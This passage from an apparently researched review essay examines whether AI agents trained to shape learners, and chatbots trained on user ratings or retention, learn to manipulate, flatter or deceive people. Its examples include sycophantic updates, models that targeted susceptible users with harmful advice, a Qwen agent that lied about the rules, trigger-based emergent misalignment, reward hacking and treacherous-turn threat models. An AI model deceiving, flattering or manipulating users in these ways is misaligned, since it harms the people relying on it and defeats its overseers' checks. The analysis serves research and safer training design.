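The results depend on conditions the researchers chose. They wrote the situations so that harmful replies would often earn the best ratings, and no real person took part. They argue that a small share of real users probably does reward bad advice some of the time, and the 2% experiment suggests that a small share is enough. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. Those cases are a reason for concern, but a handful of them can't show that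 the training was the cause.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides a partial check with real people. El and Zou trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer to a rival's. The share of messages with false or harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the increases are large only in relative terms. Disinformation in one model's posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the two exceptions, the other model's posts became less false.

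El and Zou then showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained version of a model and one from the original, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained version's description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost the same as the 55.9% it had won with simulated customers. So persuasive gains from simulated audiences can carry over to people, at least in their stated preferences.

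### How far this is from opponent shaping

Unlike a shaper's co-players, Williams and colleagues' simulated users carried nothing over from one conversation to the next, and the model replied only once or twice in each conversation. The models learned what to tell users to get a good rating, but had no opportunity to learn that flattering a user might make that user easier to please in later conversations.

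Action advice comes closest to shaping. After the model's first reply, the user decides whether to do the risky thing. Users who do it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model therefore gets its reward partly by changing what the user does, but only over a single step.

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the models did not become much more harmful than those trained on shorter conversations. The researchers attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. Neither the shorter nor the longer runs provide much evidence about a model rewarded for its effect on the same person over many weeks.

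### Training and selection with real users

Companies have trained chatbots on real users' reactions, although mostly one reply at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot replies users would mark with a heart emoji. Meta then used these predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the chatbot, with different weights on the heart reward, each answered at least a million prompts from users.

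| Weight on the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The trained chatbots were more cheerful and said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing.

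This is a crude trick, and it shows how much the time span of the reward matters. A chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking would have no reason to send them away. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who give more of them are more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They list retention, engagement and trust among the signals they would like to train on next. A reward for retention would arrive days after a conversation and depend on what had happened to the user in between, so training on it would be much closer to how a shaper is trained.

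Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than hearts are. Simulated users could make long-term rewards more practical. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that draws on 636 million recorded events from 2.5 million users. Given a person's last 150 interactions, it predicts whether they will like, share, save or dislike the next item. A developer could use such a simulator to try out long sequences of recommendations, whether or not they meant to train a shaper. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their steering agents in much the same way, using networks fitted to records of at most a few hundred people.

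Companies also select between finished versions of a chatbot, as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop selected between recommenders. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

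The version then passed a second stage of selection. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on some of its users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who had tried it liked it.

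Return visits measure behaviour over a longer period than a rating of one reply does, so this selection could have favoured a version because it changed people's habits. There is no evidence that it did. People may just have liked being flattered, and choosing once from a few candidates is a much weaker selection pressure than the repeated copying in PBT. Still, the company could have selected for dependence on the chatbot without rewarding any reply for it, by repeatedly picking the version people returned to most.

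In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first responded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce flattery that people later regret. But Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that it is also risky, because a long-term measure rewards lasting changes in users, including changes in what satisfies them.

### How much slow, covert influence achieves

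A chatbot with a long-term reward could do serious harm only if small influences add up over many conversations. The best direct evidence so far suggests they may add up to very little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

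| Type of persuasion | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, covert | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One conversation, open | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation was about ten times as effective on the attitude scale and about 20 times on the policy question. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that nobody has to have with a chatbot in ordinary use. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the outside world.

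AI can persuade people in an open argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. The paper attributes this advantage to the amount of information AI can produce quickly. With coaching, the human experts matched an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that slips an occasional remark into conversations about other things can't make much use of this advantage, which may partly explain why covert persuasion did so poorly.

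The experiment is weaker evidence about shapers, because nobody trained the covert chatbot on how people's views changed. The chatbot could not learn which remarks worked on which person, as the steering agents of Dezfouli and colleagues did in choice tasks. It also addressed the subject only when it came up, whereas a chatbot rewarded for changing minds might learn to raise it.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. A shift of 1 percentage point could mean that half of a susceptible 2% changed sides and nobody else did. Velez and colleagues' chatbot did not single out susceptible people, but Williams and colleagues' models learned to do so without being instructed to.

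Political opinions may also be unusually hard to change. People already have views on economic policy, hear about it from many other sources and rarely discuss it with a chatbot. The rewards that companies use depend on whether people approve of the chatbot's answers and whether they come back, and every conversation gives the chatbot a chance to affect both. Its failure to change someone's mind about economics over eight weeks is therefore weak evidence about how much it could change their habits in the same time.

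## Whether a learned strategy becomes a general disposition

An agent that exploits learners in one game may be harmless everywhere else. Its behavior in that game doesn't establish a general disposition to manipulate, because training could produce at least three things that look the same there. One is a game-specific strategy that earns a lot against the co-players it trained with. Another is a conditional policy that identifies who can be exploited and treats everyone else fairly. The most worrying is a general tendency to take advantage of others, even outside games.

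| What training produced | Evidence needed | Closest evidence from shapers |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for one game | High reward in the training game | M-FOS, ShapeLLM |
| A conditional policy | One agent, with no further training, exploits some co-players and cooperates with others | DUOS, and to a small extent Advantage Alignment |
| A general tendency | More harmful behaviour where there is no game, compared with the same model after harmless training | None |

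The shaping experiments hardly tested for a general tendency. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried their trained pairs of language models on games of different lengths and got similar results, but each shaper faced the same co-player in the same game as in training. The Advantage Alignment agents in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* faced unfamiliar co-players, but only in the game they had trained on. The agents that steered people were tested with new people on the same tasks. Wang's Foresight Policy Optimization did produce gains beyond its training games, but in reasoning skill.

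Other research has looked for this kind of spread more directly, by training language models on simple games with ordinary reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning them on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to other games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained the same small Gemma model that ShapeLLM used, on a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. The model played against tit-for-tat or against another learning model. The researchers compared several rewards:

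- The selfish reward was the model's own points.
- The "deontological" reward took away 3 points whenever the model defected against a co-player that had just cooperated.
- The "utilitarian" reward was the sum of both players' points.

The selfish model learned to defect against tit-for-tat, which earned it 1 point per round when steady cooperation would have earned 3. It had therefore learned to take the immediate payoff, which is different from learning to exploit other players.

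Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new labels for the moves and a co-player that moved at random. Each model played much as it had in the prisoner's dilemma. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games, so it seems to have carried a principle over from the prisoner's dilemma.

The utilitarian model shows why that reading is risky. It cooperated in every game, including one where both players get 4 points if they both "defect" and only 1 if they both "cooperate". With a random co-player, cooperating in that game gives the pair an average of 1 point per round, while defecting would give them 4. The model had apparently learned to pick the cooperative move whatever it led to, because a model that had learned to value the total would have defected.

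Tennant and colleagues also tried prompts without payoffs. In one, they told the model only that it was playing a game with another agent and what that agent's last move was. The selfish model defected against a cooperator more often than chance, and the researchers suggest that selfishness learned in one scenario can lead to selfish behaviour in others.

The researchers' own checks weaken this conclusion considerably. In training, the cooperative move was called "action1" and the other "action2". When the researchers swapped the meanings of these labels, the selfish model kept choosing "action2" and so looked very moral. With the new labels, "action3" and "action4", reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, although other orderings made little difference. In the prompts without payoffs, "defecting" meant choosing the higher-numbered label, so the result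 could reflect a preference for one label over another.

A more natural prompt replaced the payoffs with a choice between helping a flatmate clean the house and waiting for the flatmate to clean it alone. The models' choices were closer to random here, though the selfish model still leaned towards waiting and the moral ones towards helping. Helping was still "action3", so the same doubt applies. *MoralReason* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the test games are too similar to the training game to show that a moral framework has generalised.

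### From games to ordinary situations

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) repeated this kind of training on larger models and tested them on 30 short stories. In one, a shopkeeper has to choose between a poor family that needs medicine and an impatient rich customer. The model picks one of four actions, and each action has a score for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, with lower averages being better.

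| Model | No game training | Selfish reward | Game points plus a moral reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.065 |

If selfish play had made the models generally selfish, the scores in the selfish column should be worse than those in the untrained column. That is true only of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, which also got worse with the moral reward, so the cause may have been the training itself rather than the selfish reward. With only 30 stories and such low scores, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

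The moral reward did have a wider effect on the largest model, but not all of it was good. With the moral reward, the model's accuracy on a separate test of moral judgement fell from 78% to 66.5%, while the selfish version scored 77.5%.

*Pedagogical Games* has the clearest evidence that game training can change behaviour elsewhere. A language model trained only on numerical games, with moral rewards and no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the training used repeated public-goods games, not two-player games of reciprocity. Nearly all the shaping experiments on language models used two-player games, so they would be unlikely to produce a general tendency if the effects of selfish rewards generalise in the same way as those of moral rewards. They may not, and training on group games could carry more risk.

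### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning on bad behaviour can change a model's behaviour much more broadly than training on these games did. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to give insecure code to users who had not asked for it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

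In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the bad examples are only part of the training data, as they usually would be in practice. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. But when the instructions also told the model to write its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 25%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

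The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

If training on games works the same way, a shaper could behave well in ordinary conversation but badly when a prompt resembles the game. Singh's stories involve no points, rounds or repeated dealings with a counterpart, so they probably wouldn't reveal this. A better test would be to have the model haggle with a supplier over several weeks, for example, and check whether it misleads the supplier more than the original model does.

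Emergent misalignment is real, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was more severe in larger models, and stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of performance on the intended task. If the spread of strategies learned in games also depends on model size, the two-billion-parameter model used by Tennant and colleagues and in ShapeLLM is poorly suited to detecting it.

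Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly reverses it, but most of that effect disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers after fine-tuning from the model's internal activity beforehand. Some of what looks like a new disposition therefore depends on what the model was already like.

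Two models with the same misalignment rate can also misbehave in entirely different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Its tests therefore measure eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compare each model with one given similar but harmless training. A claim that shaping makes a model manipulative would need the same sort of comparison, because training could make a model ruder or less coherent without making it more manipulative.

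### How the behaviour is framed

What a model learns also depends on the apparent reason for the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained some models on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. They propose that this is because an assistant needs bad intentions to slip insecure code to an unsuspecting user, but not to write it for a teacher.

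Dubiński and colleagues found that this protection is incomplete. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

Developers use the same idea in inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable. Anthropic researchers have tried it against reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the model's designers did not intend. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the model such hacks were allowed substantially reduced the spread from hacking to other kinds of misbehaviour in Anthropic's reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In the same research, a model later trained on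 human feedback was still misaligned in some contexts.

Reward hacking is a closer parallel to shaping than insecure code is, because the model finds the behaviour itself and reward reinforces it. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers. The researchers instructed the model to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and kept that instruction in the prompt during training. Afterwards, the instruction still triggered misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. Similar but harmless instructions no longer triggered any.

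The prompts in the game experiments may have accidentally inoculated the models against generalizing selfish behavior. Tennant and colleagues asked the model which action would earn "the highest possible score in points", so a model that defected was following instructions. Taking points from a co-player in a game also breaks no obvious rule. This could explain why the selfishness trained in games spread so little, but the small size of the models or the choice of games could also explain it.

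This protection would be weaker for a model that learned to lie in conversation, as did the Qwen agent that misled GPT-OSS-120B about the rules and the booking assistants that Williams and colleagues trained. Lying to someone who relies on the statement looks more like slipping insecure code to a user than like making a move in a game. Such lying could have spread even if a general test found no sign of it, as the fish recipes show.

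### Building trust and then exploiting it

M-FOS and the trustee MAX treated their co-players well at first and exploited them later. People who worry about advanced AI fear a similar sequence on a larger scale, called a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while people can still correct it and acts against them once it can get away with it.

The argument for the comparison is that neither agent changed its aims partway through. The same policy produced the early generosity, which looked like honest reciprocity, and the later exploitation. Training selected that policy because it earned the most over the whole run.

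One objection to comparing M-FOS to a treacherous turn is that a network so small has no concept of trust, and no goal that could outlast the game. Its trainers could also watch it exploit learners throughout training, and the exploitation was part of what they were rewarding. A treacherous turn is frightening because the harmful behavior does not appear in training, and because its targets include the people who are supposed to be in control.

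The point about concepts does not hold for large language models, which are trained on many accounts of people winning and abusing trust. The Qwen agent shows that reinforcement learning can train a model to use its command of language to mislead a counterpart. Such models also use the same weights inside and outside games.

The point about goals is stronger, because none of the experiments shows that a language model trained on games has any goals after the game ends. ShapeLLM doesn't even clearly show the two-stage pattern in a finished model, because its shaper's weights were still changing between the stages. Testing whether the shaper had learned to build trust first would require freezing its weights and pairing it with a new learner.

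The argument about long-term reward applies to language models without any assumption about concepts or goals. If a company rewarded a chatbot for what a user did over several months, early honesty could increase the chatbot's reward by making a later deception more effective, as early repayments did for MAX. The trainers could still catch this by looking at whole relationships, but they would learn very little from checking single conversations from the first few weeks.

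## Training choices that favour exploitation or reciprocity

Most of the experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing two of them can suggest which training choice mattered but can't confirm it. The payoffs in the table come from different games, so each is comparable only with the baseline beside it.

| Experiment | Agent's reward | Training population | Could the co-player punish or shape back? | Co-player's payoff (no-shaper baseline) |
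|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS with PPO | own points | naive learners | no | −2.14 (−1.98) |
| M-FOS with the genetic algorithm | own points | naive learners | no | −1.69 (−1.98) |
| M-FOS with copies of itself | own points | naive learners, then copies | yes | −1.01 (−1.98) |
| COALA-PG, mixed population | own points | naive learners and shapers | shapers could | shapers cooperated with each other (no baseline) |
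| In-context learners | own points | random fixed strategies and other learners | learners could | learners cooperated with each other (no baseline) |
| ShapeLLM | own points | one naive learner | no | 0.10 (1.00) |
| ShapeLLM, changed payoff | own points plus a bonus for mutual cooperation | one naive learner | no | 2.86 (1.00) |
| Advantage Alignment, Trust-and-Split | own points, with an added term in the update | current and earlier selves | yes | 41.6 (27.5) |
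| MAX | own units | simulated investors | could stop investing | no figure |
| FAIR | a small gap between the totals | simulated investors | could stop investing | no figure |
| The Good Shepherd | participants' earnings | naive learners | could stop contributing | higher than under an equal split |
| Chatbots trained on ratings | user's rating | simulated users, some of whom approved of harm | could give a low rating | no figure |

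Punishing here means giving up some of one's own payoff to make the other side worse off. A naive learner defects only when defecting looks more rewarding.

In both cases where the co-player fell below its baseline, the shaper was rewarded only for its own points and its co-players could not punish it. These conditions don't guarantee severe harm, because the M-FOS agent trained with the genetic algorithm also met both conditions and left its co-player above the baseline.

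### Whose payoff the reward counts

The evidence is strongest that the reward affects whether a shaper exploits or reciprocates. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised one of the shaper's payoffs, the outcome changed from its co-player earning almost nothing to nearly full cooperation. They also loosened the limit on how far each update could move the shaper's policy, from 0.0001 to 0.2. That probably didn't cause the change, because another of their shapers, with the looser limit and the standard payoffs, exploited its co-player just as thoroughly as the first had.

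MAX and FAIR provide a second controlled comparison, and there the difference held up with real people.

Training models on a shared reward can produce cooperation without reciprocity. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that baseline models trained on the sum of both players' points cooperated with each other in Trust-and-Split, unlike those trained on their own points. But the cooperators were easy to exploit, probably because they had trained only with partners who shared their reward and had never needed to retaliate.

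None of these experiments rewarded a shaper for finishing ahead of its co-player. The expectation that such a reward favours extortion is based on the scores of four fixed programs and on students who extorted each other when offered a bonus for winning. The Good Shepherd provides only a contrast, not a controlled comparison, because the selfish agents in the same study played different games.

### Who is in the training population

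Controlled comparisons also support the view that the training population affects whether agents cooperate, at least in small networks. Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from the population, and Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies. In both cases, cooperation gave way to defection although the reward had not changed. These results are evidence of how capable agents treat each other, but much weaker evidence of how they treat someone who cannot shape them in return.

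For language models, the closest test is an ablation of Advantage Alignment that removed the games against stored earlier versions of the agents. Without these games, the agents' average score in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about what two greedy agents earn. Removing them made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma and Trust-and-Split. So even a population made up only of an agent's own earlier versions can matter, but apparently only in some games, and each ablation had only three runs.

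### More than two players

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) placed one shaper, SHAPER, the successor to M-FOS, among two, three or four naive learners. They played many-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift and the tragedy of the commons. In Snowdrift, one person who shovels clears the road for everybody. In the tragedy of the commons, everyone benefits if enough players make a sacrifice.

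The shaper exploited its co-players in all three-player games but had mixed success in larger groups. The gain in the group's total welfare over naive learning also shrank as the number of players grew. Total welfare can rise while the naive learners lose, so it doesn't show whether the shaper helped them.

A likely reason for the weaker effect is that a shaper makes one move that affects everyone, so it cannot reward one player and punish another. In the prisoner's dilemma studied, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives every other player 2. Suppose the shaper cooperates with a probability equal to the share of co-players who cooperated in the last round. With one co-player, this is tit-for-tat, and a co-player who cooperates gets 2 points back. With two co-players, each gets back an average of 1 point for cooperating, which only offsets the point lost, and with four, each gets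 back half a point. The shaper could instead cooperate only when everyone else has, but then a single defector would remove the others' incentive to cooperate.

The share of players who must cooperate affects how easy a game is to learn, as well as their number. The tragedy of the commons required at least three cooperators in both the four-player and the five-player version. Players moving at random meet that requirement 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% of the time in a group of five, so the larger game was easier to learn.

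Adding more shapers raised total welfare in Snowdrift, because the shapers got a naive learner to do the shovelling. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers and fell when shapers became a majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. Souly and colleagues trained the shapers in fixed groups and kept the most successful groups, which may have favoured teaming up against the naive learners. The fall in welfare may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against relying on shapers to restrain each other.

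Advantage Alignment has a different problem with larger groups. In Duque and colleagues' version of the rule for many players, the added term multiplies the agent's running score by the sum of all the other players' advantages. The running score doesn't record who caused a bad result, so the term gives the agent as much reason to hurt a bystander as the culprit. Their agents still cooperated in simulations with seven or eight players, but all the players had trained with the same method.

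### How many of the co-player's updates count

The best evidence on this choice comes from LOLA, because Meulemans and colleagues changed only the number of simulated updates. LOLA agents that simulated more updates tried to extort their opponents instead of cooperating.

Crediting actions for their effects on later games doesn't always favour exploitation. With the COALA-PG rule, which weights later games more heavily than the M-FOS rule does, shapers in a mixed population cooperated with each other instead of defecting. The longer horizon seems to make an agent better at shaping, and the reward and the co-players determine whether it uses that ability to exploit or to cooperate.

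The controlled experiments with population-based training showed that selecting between finished systems can also extend the horizon. The claim that companies' tests of chatbots have the same effect is still an extrapolation.

### What the shaper knows about its co-player

In a controlled test, Weis and colleagues found that just telling agents whom they faced turned cooperation into defection. Those agents were equal in ability. The chatbots that used notes to single out users suggest a different danger, but the follow-up experiments removed the notes and also changed the mix of users, so they don't isolate the effect of the notes.

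A shaper may also need to know what its co-player wants. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a steering player that knows its own payoffs but not the learner's. The steering player knows only that the learner uses some "no-regret" algorithm. Regret is the difference between what the learner would have earned by playing its best single strategy throughout and what it actually earned. An algorithm is no-regret if regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does.

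The steering player aims for the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which it commits to the strategy that earns it the most when the other player responds with its best reply. Earlier work showed that a player who knows a no-regret learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this result in almost all games. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so against every no-regret learner without knowing the learner's payoffs.

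Their proof uses two games that look identical to the steering player. In this version, one of their constants is set at 0.1.

| Steering player's move | Learner's move | Steering player's reward | Learner's reward, game 1 | Learner's reward, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top | Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1 the learner always prefers right, so the steering player's best option is to play bottom, which earns it 0.1 per round. In game 2 the steering player could play top slightly more than half the time. The learner would then prefer left, and the steering player would average almost 0.5 per round.

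Suppose the learner plays right in every round. To do well in game 1, a steering player has to play bottom almost always, since each play of top loses it 0.1. In game 2 it sees the same moves from the learner, so it plays the same way and gets 0.1 instead of nearly 0.5. The learner has no reason for regret, because right is the best reply to bottom in both games. If the steering player tries top often enough that always playing right would cause the learner regret, the learner switches to a standard no-regret algorithm. But a steering player that tries top that often loses too much in game 1.

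A player who knew the learner's payoffs could steer it in both games, so the obstacle is finding them out. An estimate is enough if it captures how the learner ranks its options against each possible strategy. The steering player then commits to a strategy slightly less greedy than the ideal one, so that small errors in the estimate don't lead the learner to choose the wrong reply.

A steering player that knows how the learner updates can use this to estimate the learner's payoffs. If a learner with two moves always shifts towards the better reply to the last round, the direction of each shift shows which move it prefers. The steering player can then search for the point where the preference flips. If the steering player knows the learner's exact update formula and step sizes, it can work out the payoffs from the size of each shift, even with some noise. In both cases, the steering player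 explores for a small part of the game and then commits to a strategy.

The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about naive learners, which reveal their preferences whenever they update. It is also a worst-case result, because it assumes a learner designed to frustrate one particular steering player. A person who hides what they would accept is somewhat like that learner, but a company with records of thousands of earlier customers may still be able to estimate what that person would accept.

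### The optimiser

The two M-FOS agents at the top of the table had the same reward and kind of co-player, but different optimisers and batch sizes. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, with batches of 4,096 games for PPO and 128 for the genetic algorithm. The comparison therefore shows that the whole training procedure matters, but it doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect. The order reversed against LOLA, so neither optimiser is inherently safer.

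Advantage Alignment also depends on technical details that seem unrelated to fairness. Without the comparison between games that start from the same random seed, the language models' average score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0. That is close to what greedy agents earn, but here the score was low because the model had barely learned anything. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that training has made an agent selfish.

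### Whether the co-player can punish, leave or shape back

Controlled experiments support the idea that agents cooperate more when their opponents can shape them in return. Meulemans and colleagues and Weis and colleagues each took agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other, and the agents became more cooperative.

The evidence on punishment is more mixed. Two Qwen agents had the same kind of training, and one exploited GPT-OSS-120B while the other learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent. But these frozen opponents differed in much more than how readily they retaliated, so retaliation may not explain the different results. In the case where students punished programs for extortion, the programs did not learn from the punishment.

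None of the shaping experiments compared co-players who could leave with otherwise identical ones who could not. The closest controlled evidence comes from people, and it concerns the power to replace a co-player rather than the power to leave. Players extorted more often when they could replace a co-player who resisted. A right to leave should protect customers with an alternative, but it may do little if the company can easily replace them.

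### Two plans for a negotiating agent

Suppose a broadband company trains a language model to negotiate yearly renewals. A year's service is worth €300 to each customer and costs the company €200, so a price of €250 splits the gain equally. Six in ten customers will pay up to €290. The rest refuse to pay more than €260, even though any price below €300 would leave them better off.

The company considers two plans, both with the same model and optimiser.

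| Choice | Profit plan | Capped plan | What the capped plan's choice should favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | profit | profit, minus €2 for each euro charged above €250 | an equal split | controlled comparisons in games; extrapolated to bargaining |
| Training population | simulated customers who all pay up to €290 | simulations fitted to real customers, including those who walk away | prices that more people accept | a controlled test with people in a public-goods game; extrapolated to prices |
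| Credit | profit over five renewals | profit from one renewal | no cheap first year used to set up later increases | controlled for small programs; extrapolated to customers |
| Information | notes on the customer's history and character | the current contract | the same terms for everyone | mainly the chatbots that targeted some users; extrapolated |

Simple arithmetic gives the most profitable behaviour for a single renewal. In the first three rows, the reward is profit alone. The second and third rows also include the capped plan's more realistic customers.

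| What the agent trains on | Price for customers who pay up to €290 | Price for customers who leave above €260 | Average profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, customers who never walk away | €290 | €290, so they leave | €54 |
| Profit, realistic customers it cannot tell apart | €260 | €260 | €60 |
| Profit, realistic customers it can tell apart | €290 | €260 | €78 |
| Capped reward, realistic customers | €250 | €250 | €50 |

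Realistic customers push the price down only while the agent cannot tell them apart. Once it has the notes, customers who walk away protect only themselves. They also protect the others only if enough of them walk away. If fewer than a third did, charging everyone €290 would be more profitable than charging €260. The long games against a known computer suggest that customers may walk away less often from a machine than from a person, but the students in those games were playing for points rather than buying broadband.

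The cap works whether or not the agent can tell customers apart, so it is the choice to rely on most. The penalty must exceed €1 for each euro above the cap, or raising the price would still be profitable. The company also has to decide what a fair price is, and a strong optimiser might move the charge into fees that the penalty doesn't cover. The cap also costs the company €28 per customer compared with the most profitable alternative.

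The expectation about credit is much less certain. Over five renewals, the profit plan could reward building trust with a cheap first year, then raising the price once the customer has stopped comparing prices. MAX did something similar over ten rounds, but nobody has trained a language model on the same customers' decisions over several years. Crediting one renewal at a time removes the reward for this strategy from training, but it could come back if the company tested several versions of the agent and kept the one with the highest five-year profit.

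Neither plan penalises lying. If a customer would leave at any price above €260, an agent on the profit plan could gain €30 by convincing them that no other provider serves their street. An agent on the capped plan would gain nothing by telling that customer the same lie, because they would already pay €250, but it would still gain by telling it to a customer who was holding out for €230.
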